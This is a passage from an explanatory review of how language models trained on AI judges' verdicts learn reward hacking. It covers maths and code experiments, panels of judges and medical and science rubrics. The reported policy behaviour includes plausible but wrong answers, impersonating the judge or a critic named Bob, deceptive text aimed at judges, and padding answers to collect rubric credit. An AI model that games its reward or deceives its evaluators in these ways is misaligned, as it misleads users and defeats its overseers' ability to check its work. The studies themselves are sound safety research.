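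Whether the student learns the judge's mistakes depends largely on whether it can predict them. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 30 out of 100 similar answers, at random. The student can't tell which 30, so its best guess for an answer of this kind is the verdict the judge gave on the other 70. Training on many labels can then make the student more accurate than the judge. But if the judge approves every solution with tidy steps and a wrong final sum, its labels for such solutions all agree, and the student can't tell from them that they are wrong.

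Burns and colleagues tested two kinds of label error with simple classifiers on science questions. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the labels came from a classifier that used only some of the student's features, the student could reproduce that classifier's errors and was only slightly more accurate than it. In a more extreme test, they made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's label into every prompt. The student then recovered about 0.2% of the gap, compared with around 20% on the original tasks.

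An AI judge's mistakes are probably closer to predictable than to random. Judges from different companies accept many of the same wrong answers, which suggests that something about those answers misleads them. In Zhou's main experiment, the policy started as a copy of its judge, so it could presumably represent whatever misled the judge.

### Copying a judge and optimising against it

Even the experiments by Burns and colleagues leave out an important part of the problem, because they used a fixed set of examples and the student could not affect which ones the supervisor labelled. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers that the judge reads, so how often the judge makes each mistake changes as the policy changes.

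A policy might give two kinds of wrong answers. The judge always rejects the common kind, which makes up 95% of them, and always accepts the rare kind, which makes up 5%, so its false-positive rate is 5%. A student that copied this judge perfectly would misjudge only 5% of those wrong answers. But a policy that trains against the judge gets reward for the rare kind and none for the common kind, so it writes the rare kind more often. Once the rare kind makes up 90% of the wrong answers, the false-positive rate is 90%, although the judge has not changed.

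A developer could train a strong reward model on a weak judge's labels and hope that it becomes more accurate than the judge. Reinforcement learning would then optimise a language model against that reward model, the same kind of optimisation that Gao and colleagues studied. Burns and colleagues did not study this step, and they list their trained models' robustness to optimisation as an open question.

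A judge's mistakes would do much less harm if they were random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes GRPO when t and f, the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers, stay fixed during training. On average, a correct answer's normalized reward exceeds a wrong answer's by (t − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With Zhou's starting rates, the gap is about 0.69, compared with 2.46 for gold labels. Learning would be slower, but it would still go in the right direction unless f exceeded t.

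Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and patterned mistakes. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, using an exact checker to which they added deliberate errors. Random errors at moderate rates slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Then they made the checker accept any wrong answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the models' wrong answers. Almost every attempt earned full reward, and learning stalled below the level reached with a correct checker.

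In other runs the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly, but their accuracy levelled off too early. When it was "python", they learned to write what looked like program code followed by an arbitrary number for its output, and accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The false-positive rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low, as in the example of the rare kind of error. But a pattern does this much harm only if the models can exploit it, and one that they could hardly exploit only delayed learning. Keywords are cruder than anything a real judge is likely to respond to, so the experiment shows the harm that patterned errors can cause but not how often they cause it.

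Naturally occurring errors can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming tasks with tests that let some faulty programs through but still passed correct programs more often than wrong ones. The share of false positives stayed flat or drifted down, in line with the theory for random errors. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to real bugs concentrated on particular tasks, which the average concealed. Code tests may also be a favourable case, because a faulty program must run and produce the expected output to pass even a weak test. A faulty argument can pass an AI judge that cannot check it just by reading well.

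## Approval without accuracy in maths and code experiments

In 2026, Zhou, Wang and a Google DeepMind team (Kenton and colleagues) each trained language models on an AI judge's verdicts and separately measured the models' accuracy against gold labels. In most of their runs, the judge's approval rose while accuracy stayed flat, fell, or rose briefly and then fell. The table shows which model judged which.

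| Experiment | Policy | Judge | Task | Judge compared with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, main runs | Qwen3-4B | The same model | Grade-school maths | Equal |
| Zhou, second model family | Gemma-3-12B | The same model | Grade-school maths | Equal |
| Zhou, selection without training | Qwen3-1.7B | The same model, then larger ones | Programming | Equal, then larger |
| Wang | Qwen2.5 with 0.5B or 1.5B parameters | Eight models, 0.6B to 8B | Grade-school maths | At least as large, with one exception |
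| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Competition maths | Weaker once training is under way |

Only the Google DeepMind experiment uses a judge that is clearly weaker than the policy. The two smaller studies are still useful because their controls help separate the judge's effect from other causes. All three are preprints.

### A model that approves its own wrong answers

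In Zhou's main experiment, a form of self-play, Qwen3-4B both wrote the answers and judged them. Zhou trained it for two rounds on preference pairs from its own verdicts, with 128 GSM8K questions in each round. Zhou ran the experiment with three random seeds and tested the resulting models on 1,319 held-out questions.

On average, approval rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy slipped from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge-truth gap reached 73.5 percentage points, close to its ceiling of 79.1. In the run for which Zhou gives detailed rates, the judge ended up accepting 91% of the wrong answers and about 97% of the correct ones. Roughly 79% of its approvals were then mistaken, about the same share as if it had approved every answer.

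Since the judge and the policy are the same model, the judge might have become more lenient during training. Zhou ruled this out by having the original, untrained model judge the new answers. On 128 of the test questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterwards. The number of wrong answers barely changed. In the same test with larger models, the acceptance rate rose from 44% to 93% for Qwen3-8B and from 60% to 89% for Qwen3-14B. Training must therefore have made the errors in the policy's answers harder for the judge to catch.

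The training recipe might also have raised approval regardless of the reward. To check this, Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with gold labels and kept the algorithm and data the same. Training on the judge's verdicts raised approval by 14 points and left accuracy flat, while training on gold labels moved the judge-truth gap by less than one point and raised accuracy by three points. This is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the rise in approval. It is weaker evidence that the judge prevented the policy from learning, because the policy learned very little in so short a training run even with gold labels.

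The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so the policy had not simply learned to pad its answers. They were neatly structured but arithmetically wrong. Most of the change came early. When Zhou continued training for five rounds, approval stayed near 90% and accuracy on the 128-question subset showed no clear change.

### Errors that other judges accept too

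If the policy had learned only the peculiarities of its own judge, a different judge should have caught the new errors. Zhou had four other models, not used in the training, judge the answers. The table covers one of the three runs, and the last row shows the unanimous panel from the earlier comparison.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | Correct answers accepted after |
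|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% | 64% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training than before. Llama looks the most resistant, but it also accepted fewer correct answers (65%, down from 75%), so it too became much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The panel's 55% comes from its best run, and its average over the three runs was 65%.

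Zhou assumes that every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it is, which gives a mathematical reason to expect a panel to share its members' weakness. For example, suppose half of the policy's wrong answers are tidy and half are sloppy, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the tidy ones and 30% of the sloppy ones. Each judge then accepts 60% of all the wrong answers. All three accept 73% of the tidy answers (0.9³) and 3% of the sloppy ones (0.3³), or 38% overall. If the judges' errors were unrelated, all three would accept only 22% (0.6³).

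If training makes every wrong answer tidy, a panel that must approve unanimously accepts 73% of them. A majority vote does worse, with acceptance rising from 59% to 97%. The same problem affects any voting rule in which an extra approval never hurts an answer, because every judge is more likely to approve a more plausible answer.

Zhou's measurements after training are consistent with this. If the judges' errors were independent, then at the individual rates in the table they would all accept the same wrong answer 47% of the time. They actually did so 55% of the time. Before training, the expected rate was 24% and the actual rate was 44%. Overlap between the judges' errors therefore adds 8 percentage points after training, down from 20, and most of the panel's failure comes from each judge accepting more wrong answers than it used to.

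This argument holds only if the judges share a weakness. If one judge looked for arithmetic slips and another for misread questions, a policy that learned to satisfy one would not automatically satisfy the other. Zhou tested something close to this by training the policy on the panel's joint verdict. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. A shared weakness would produce this result, although Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as one panel member and so isn't an entirely independent check. Training a Qwen policy on Llama's verdicts alone also left a gap of about 40 points.

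Larger panels may not add much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Applying the same formula to the correlations between Zhou's three judges, which ranged from 0.29 to 0.38, gives 1.7 to 1.9 votes. Kohli trained no policy, and he took the majority view of 100 people as the truth on sentences about which people often disagree. His result therefore supports the claim that judges err together, but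 not the claim that training makes this worse.

### When the gap stays small

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low in the main runs. Qwen3-4B can solve most grade-school problems if it reasons first, so Zhou switched its reasoning off, which left the policy with many wrong answers that it could make more convincing.

With reasoning on, accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model began at 89% accuracy and the gap was −4 points, so the judge rejected correct answers more often than it approved wrong ones. Zhou reports no reward hacking there, but the gap could not have exceeded 11 points at that accuracy, so TruthfulQA was unlikely to show a large effect.

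The gap between approval and accuracy can be small even when the judge misses many errors. In one run with reasoning on, the policy got about 16% of a set of altered grade-school problems wrong, and after training, the judge accepted 54% of those wrong answers. This was a single run, but it suggests that the danger is in questions near the limit of the policy's ability, even if the policy does well on average.

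Larger models were no safer when their accuracy was low. Zhou repeated the terse-format experiment with Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, each judging its own answers. They started at 18% to 42% accuracy and finished with gaps of 53 to 64 points between approval and accuracy.

It's less clear how well a model with its reasoning switched off represents a model trying its best on a hard problem. Its terse answers give a judge fewer steps in which to notice a mistake. Zhou also limited the judge to 256 tokens for its verdict, which left little room for checking. Both choices probably made the judge easier to fool than it would be with longer answers and a higher token limit.

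Zhou then repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five seeds. In three of them, approval rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, approval didn't rise, so the same training recipe doesn't always produce the effect.

Unlike in the Qwen runs, answers in the affected Gemma runs became longer, and the share that hit the length limit before finishing rose from 14% to at least 40%. Zhou's observation that the accepted errors became shorter therefore holds for Qwen but not for every policy.

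### Choosing among sixteen programs

A developer can also exploit a judge's errors without training, by having a policy write several answers and keeping one that the judge accepts. Much like training, this favours answers the judge approves of, whether or not they are correct. Zhou tried this on 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with tests that show whether a program works. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them by reading them. The model could reason at length, so the result doesn't depend on suppressed reasoning.

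With one program per problem, 27% of programs passed the tests and the approval rate was 20 points higher, which implies about 47% approval. When Zhou selected from all 16 programs for each problem, 29% of the selected programs passed, but the gap grew to 59 points, which implies about 88% approval.

Part of that rise is automatic, because a judge that sees more programs is more likely to find one it accepts. But the program it accepted was hardly more likely to work, which does count against the judge. The policy may also be partly responsible for the success rate barely rising, since even a perfect judge could not have found a working program where all 16 were faulty.

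A larger judge helped, but when Qwen3-8B chose from the same programs, the excess was still 38 points. Llama-3.1-8B's results varied widely with its instructions. On the same programs and tests, its approval was 11 points below the true pass rate under a strict prompt and 72 points above it under a more lenient one. A panel also worked better on code than on maths. Before any selection, three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the faulty programs, which is far below the panel's rates on maths but still 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent.

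Selecting answers with a weak judge can improve accuracy. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used weaker judges to select answers written by Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and accuracy rose on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Their set-ups included a model that criticized the answers, so the judges had help that Zhou's did not. They also found that selecting too strongly for a judge's approval could overfit to that judge.

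### Twelve pairings with a frozen judge

Wang kept the judge separate from the policy and never updated it. He first trained two Qwen2.5 models on 2,000 worked solutions. The 0.5B model then solved 33% of 200 held-out problems, and the 1.5B model solved 61%. He next trained both models with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps under eight judges, in 12 pairings and 42 runs.

The largest gain in any pairing's average accuracy at any time during training was 3.7 points. That is about the size of the sampling error on 200 problems, and it was the best of more than 20 measurements in that pairing. Approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. The table shows the seven pairings with the 0.5B policy. The second column gives the judge's AUC before training, which is the chance that it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

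| Judge | AUC at the start | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Approval, start to step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start to steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% | 16% to 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% | 27% to 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 33% to 30% | 60% to 88% | 28% to 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 33% to 21% | 59% to 94% | 27% to 89% |
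| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 33% to 11% | 60% to 91% | 45% to 91% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 33% to 2% | 62% to 100% | 43% to 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% | 45% to 99% |

With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, the policy's answers ended up almost always wrong, yet the judge approved nearly all of them. The best judge did much better, but its acceptance of wrong answers still roughly tripled.

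Wang also trained both policies on gold labels with the same recipe and tested them on 500 problems. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its flat accuracy under AI judges does seem to be due to the judges. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9). Because it didn't clearly improve even with gold labels, its failure to improve under AI judges is little evidence against them. However, it still solved 32% of the original 200 problems at step 150 with gold labels, so the recipe alone doesn't explain the drops to 9% and 2% in the table.

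A developer who looked only at the policy's training answers could easily have missed this, because their accuracy rose early on in 11 of the 12 pairings, by 23 points for the 1.5B policy under Qwen2.5-3B. Training answers are sampled with some randomness, which makes the policy more error-prone than in Wang's tests, where it always took the most probable next token. In the four rising pairings that Wang checked, the policy had mostly learned to give its most probable answer more consistently, and that answer was right about as often as before. The same happened with gold labels. This helps anyone who samples answers at random, but the policy had learned few new solutions.

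Wang and an AI assistant read 220 answers that the software had marked wrong and the judge had accepted, and found mostly ordinary errors. The first error was a wrong plan (such as a missing step) in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. In one problem, Bernie buys two chocolates a week, and the policy had to work out how much he would save over three weeks at a shop that charges $2 each instead of one that charges $3. The policy used the $3 price for both shops and concluded that he would save nothing, and the judge accepted this.

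A few of these answers marked wrong were right. When the policy left out the usual marker, the software took the last number in the solution as its answer, so "240 oysters in 2 hours" became 2. In a separate check of 300 accepted answers, Wang found 17 such cases, 12 of them from the 1.5B policy under Qwen2.5-7B. These are too few to change the overall result, but they make the strongest judge look slightly worse than it was.

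### The judge's skill or the gap between judge and policy

Wang wanted to know whether a policy exploits a judge because the judge is poor at the task or because the judge is worse at it than the policy. A good enough judge might remain safe as policies improve if only its own skill matters, but if the gap matters, every improvement in the policy makes the same judge less reliable. Kenton and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and write that the problem gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy.

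To measure how deeply a policy exploited its judge, Wang calculated

(later false-positive rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate).

Depth is the increase in the judge's error caused by the policy, as a share of the largest increase possible. For the 0.5B policy, it is (0.47 − 0.16) / 0.84, or 0.37, under Qwen2.5-7B and 0.99 under OLMo-2-1B. Judges that discriminated better at the start tended to be fooled less deeply. Across the 12 pairings, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's starting AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Judge size was a poorer guide, since three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

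Two planned comparisons also count against the theory based on the gap between judge and policy. One compared the 0.5B policy trained under Qwen2.5-3B with the 1.5B policy trained under Qwen2.5-7B. The judge's advantage was larger in the first pairing, so under the theory the 0.5B policy should take at least as long as the 1.5B policy to exploit its judge, but it took less than a third as long.

These results still can't settle the question, because Wang's design makes the two explanations hard to separate. He defines the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the accuracy term takes only two values, so the gap is nearly the same measure as the judge's skill. The correlation between depth and the gap was −0.30. With only 12 pairings, which share judges and policies, the uncertainty range for the difference between this correlation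 and −0.69 extends to zero.

The AUC also depends on which policy the judge is scoring. Wang measured it on each policy's own answers, and all four judges paired with both policies scored lower on the stronger policy's answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 0.74 on the 0.5B policy's answers and 0.68 on the 1.5B policy's. A low AUC can therefore mean that the judge is poor, that the policy's errors are hard to spot, or both.

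Above all, Wang's experiment hardly covers the case that the gap theory is about. Eleven of the 12 pairings had a judge at least as large as the policy. In the twelfth, Qwen3-0.6B judged the 1.5B policy but was almost as good at the test problems, solving 58.5% of them compared with the policy's 61%. There was no sign that the smaller judge made things worse, but the policy under the comparison judge had already reached a depth of 0.965, so there was almost no room for a worse result.

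### A stronger policy under a weaker judge

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the closest test so far of a weak judge supervising a stronger policy. They trained the policy on the judge's verdicts, using much larger models than Wang's or Zhou's and problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also used weak judges to assess stronger models, on programming and puzzle tasks, but did not train the models on the verdicts.

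In the baseline version, the policy worked through each problem in private and then wrote a solution for the judge. The judge could reason before deciding whether the final answer was correct, but it had no reference answer and no calculator. The researchers used gold labels only to measure the results, except in one comparison run, which used them as the reward. They tested the policy on problems kept out of training.

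The judge's reward rose throughout training. The policy's accuracy first rose from slightly below the judge's 67% on these problems to a peak of 72.6%, then fell. The policy trained on gold labels peaked at 77.3%. The judge's verdicts also became less and less correlated with the truth, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for uninformative ones.

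Training with the weak judge achieved over half of the improvement available from gold labels before accuracy began to decline. But the researchers could find the peak only because they had gold labels. Developers who had only the judge would see the reward rising and have no obvious reason to stop training.

The policy also used less subtle methods than in the smaller experiments. It used authoritative language, called problems flawed, and inserted comments written as if by the judge or by a critic named Bob. The policy's instructions had told it to expect Bob, but he took no part in the baseline. About 90% of the policy's solutions included such impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

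In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types from the top of the pile whenever there is time. Letter 8 is typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The policy answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain, because it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But letter 9 might already be finished, or it might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. For each set of k letters remaining from the first seven, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all the sets gives 704. The policy's solution also included the claim that "Bob can't find flaws" and a prediction of an "easy win", and the judge accepted it.

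The policy's instructions probably encouraged this. The policy was told that it had to convince a possibly less capable judge and that an opponent would look for errors. Wang's policies were told only to solve the problem and show their reasoning, and their errors looked like ordinary mistakes. The difference may therefore come from the prompt as much as from the Gemini model's greater ability.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and the policy learned to exploit it faster. This comparison is cleaner than one between judges from different companies because the policy and the underlying judge model stayed the same. But it doesn't answer Wang's question, because weakening the judge both lowers its skill and widens the gap.

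Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions also led to faster exploitation than asking about one solution at a time. The judge often chose on grounds other than correctness, although the team had hoped that seeing a correct solution would help it recognize a wrong one.

Learning to please the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. With gold labels, the policy's reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, while with the AI judge the difference was small. The researchers suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, training on a modest number of questions where the judge can be fooled could change how a policy answers many others.

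### How much weight the experiments can bear

Accuracy rose before it fell in the Google DeepMind experiment but hardly rose in the smaller ones. The training recipes probably account for much of the difference. Training on gold labels improved the Gemini policy by more than 10 points, but improved Zhou's by only 3 and Wang's larger policy by 5. When a policy has so little to gain, even a helpful judge would produce little visible improvement. The smaller experiments are therefore better evidence about rising approval than about how much learning a weak judge prevents.

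The Google DeepMind result has its own weaknesses. It rests on three baseline runs and one run with gold labels, and outsiders can't repeat it exactly because the problems and the training algorithm are proprietary. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that a single policy learned to exploit the judge in every set-up they tried, but those set-ups all used competition mathematics. The judge and the policy also came from the same model family, so a judge from another company might have missed different errors.

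The studies are more convincing together than any one of them is alone. Approval rose more than accuracy with three training algorithms, with models from several companies, and with judges both weaker and stronger than the model being trained. However, nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, and the one result on code involved no training. Developers would also rarely need an AI judge for tasks like these, since software can check the answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble where no exact answer exists, since it is harder there to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

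## False claims in open-ended answers

Software can check the final answer to a maths problem, but a request for a biography or medical advice has no single final answer to check. A good reply may make dozens of claims, and two good replies to the same request may share only a few of them. Some claims in a reply may be hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. A judge that can miss one error in a short calculation has to find the false statements among many true ones, often with nothing to compare them with.

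### One verdict on many claims

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The biography correctly says he was born in Paris, but it calls him a flutist and the pianist Lang Lang a violinist. It also mentions the Sydney Opera House and bestselling albums, and it reads much like a concert programme, so a judge that knows little about classical music would have no reason to object.

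Researchers often measure such errors with a method called FActScore. One language model splits the text into single claims and another checks each claim against Wikipedia. The share of claims that Wikipedia supports is the text's factual precision. Checking by hand is slow. A professional fact-checker takes about nine minutes per biography, according to a figure cited by Tian and colleagues.

In ordinary preference training, the judge gives one verdict on the whole answer. Suppose an answer makes 30 claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. Only 21% of such answers would have no errors (0.95³⁰), so a judge that rejected every answer with a false claim would reject most of them. A judge is more likely to weigh the errors it detects against the answer's other qualities, including its detail. If it detects a missing topic more easily than a false date, it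 will tend to prefer longer answers.

The verdict also rewards true and false claims alike. When DPO raises the probability of a chosen answer with 27 true claims and three false ones, it reinforces all 30. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by labelling each sentence and training only on the correct content of chosen answers and the incorrect content of rejected ones. This requires a judge that can identify which sentences are correct.

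Long answers also make it harder to tell whether a model has become less truthful. If its answers grow from 20 claims with four errors to 40 claims with eight, precision stays at 80% but the number of false claims doubles. Both measures matter, and one can improve while the other worsens.

### When a stronger judge is deceived too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge that reasons at length before giving a mark could solve the problem. They used a broad mixture of user requests and, like Gao and colleagues, treated a stronger model's marks as correct. This "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, marked answers from 0 to 9 for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The researchers used about 164,000 of its marks to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave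 a mark immediately, while others also learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and reasoned before marking.

The researchers next trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges. With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually received the top mark from their own judge, while their marks from the gold-standard judge eventually fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak in the gold-standard marks, but neither a larger judge nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the fall.

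Policies trained against the reasoning judges also earned high marks from the gold-standard judge, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found text that deceived the judge instead of serving the user. The marks rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and much faster after that. The policy built on Llama-3.1-8B produced deceptive text in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. Changing the gold-standard judge's instructions to target the deception did not stop it.

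The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which a different model, GPT-4.1, compares pairs of answers. With only 8 billion parameters, it scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on difficult prompts, but a version trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers scored 86.2%. The other two policies did not score this high on the benchmark, so the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the judge.

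The smaller judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8, or 89.7 when given a list of criteria for each request. A 4B reasoning judge scored only 85.9. Yet the gold-standard judge's marks fell for policies trained against the 14B judge and rose for those trained against the 4B judge. When the researchers trained a 4B reasoning judge without the gold-standard judge's reasoning, agreement was almost unchanged at 85.1, but the policies' gold-standard marks no longer reached a high level.

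The reasoning judges may have picked up their teacher's weaknesses along with its standards, which would explain why outputs that deceived them also deceived the teacher. But GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, was deceived too, which suggests that many judges share a weakness. The experiment shows that a stronger judge's approval can be a poor substitute for truth. It doesn't show how truthful the policies were, because Liu and colleagues measured approval and did not count false claims.

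### Rubrics in medicine and science

Developers can also break the verdict into parts. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one particular request, such as "Lists at least three symptoms" or "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider". The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

A judge should find a narrow question easier than a general one about quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well narrow rubric questions work when the judge is weak. At Scale AI, they trained a 7B Qwen policy with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science requests, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 assessed the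 same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. It wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields and wrongly credited about 5%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

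| Training judge | Field | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of the early gains from training with the weaker judge were real by the panel's standard, but the later ones mostly weren't. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising. In science, the panel's reward rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35.

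Part of the rise in rejected credits may come from how the researchers count them. A criterion counts as newly credited whenever the judge accepts it after rejecting it at the previous check, so a judge that alternates between rejecting and accepting the same inadequate answer adds to the count repeatedly. These reversals could make up a larger share of the new credits once the policy has met most of the criteria it can meet.

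HealthBench, a separate test, doesn't have this problem. It consists of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and the researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

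Larger policies did not protect against a weak judge. The 14B and 32B policies earned more reward from the panel than the 7B policy did, but the panel's rejection rate for new medical credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 unearned credits into three kinds, using AI models to describe and classify them:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, for example by listing two symptoms when the rubric required three.
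- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer had left unsaid, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29%, the answer dealt with the right topic or a related idea but did not make the required claim.

The proportions were nearly the same for both training judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many of these errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists cruder weaknesses: flattery, self-praise and a bias towards long answers.

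An answer can receive unearned credit without making a false claim. If it lists two symptoms instead of three, it is incomplete, but both symptoms may be correct. The third kind of unearned credit comes closest to rewarding a false claim. For example, one rubric required the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A judge that only looked for the topic could credit an answer that had the relationship backwards.

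The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. The training judge's reward gave no such warning. Tracking the difference could help developers decide when to stop training, although they would still need good rubrics.

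### What happened to factual correctness

The clearest evidence about false claims comes from the medical run with the stronger judge. The panel compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's, this time without the rubrics, and rated both from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
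| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rating instructions defined a 5 for factual correctness as one or two incorrect claims and a 3 as three or four, so the fall in the rating amounts to roughly one more false claim per answer. When the judges had the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 86% of requests, but without them they preferred the original model on 78%. In GPT-5.4's comparisons, factual correctness got worse in all four runs, and it fell more steeply under the weaker judge.

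A more accurate judge would not have prevented this, because the rubrics gave little weight to accuracy. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and 3.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check for false statements. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, nine that require content and one that forbids false statements. A longer answer that meets three more of the nine but fails the tenth gains a net two-tenths of the possible reward. Further false statements don't lower the reward, because the answer has already failed that criterion.

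The trained policy changed in line with this incentive. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. It met 42.5% of the content criteria, up from 27.6%, with the largest rise for safety disclaimers. Among answers to the same request, those that met more content criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims, and the data don't show that each claim became more likely to be false.

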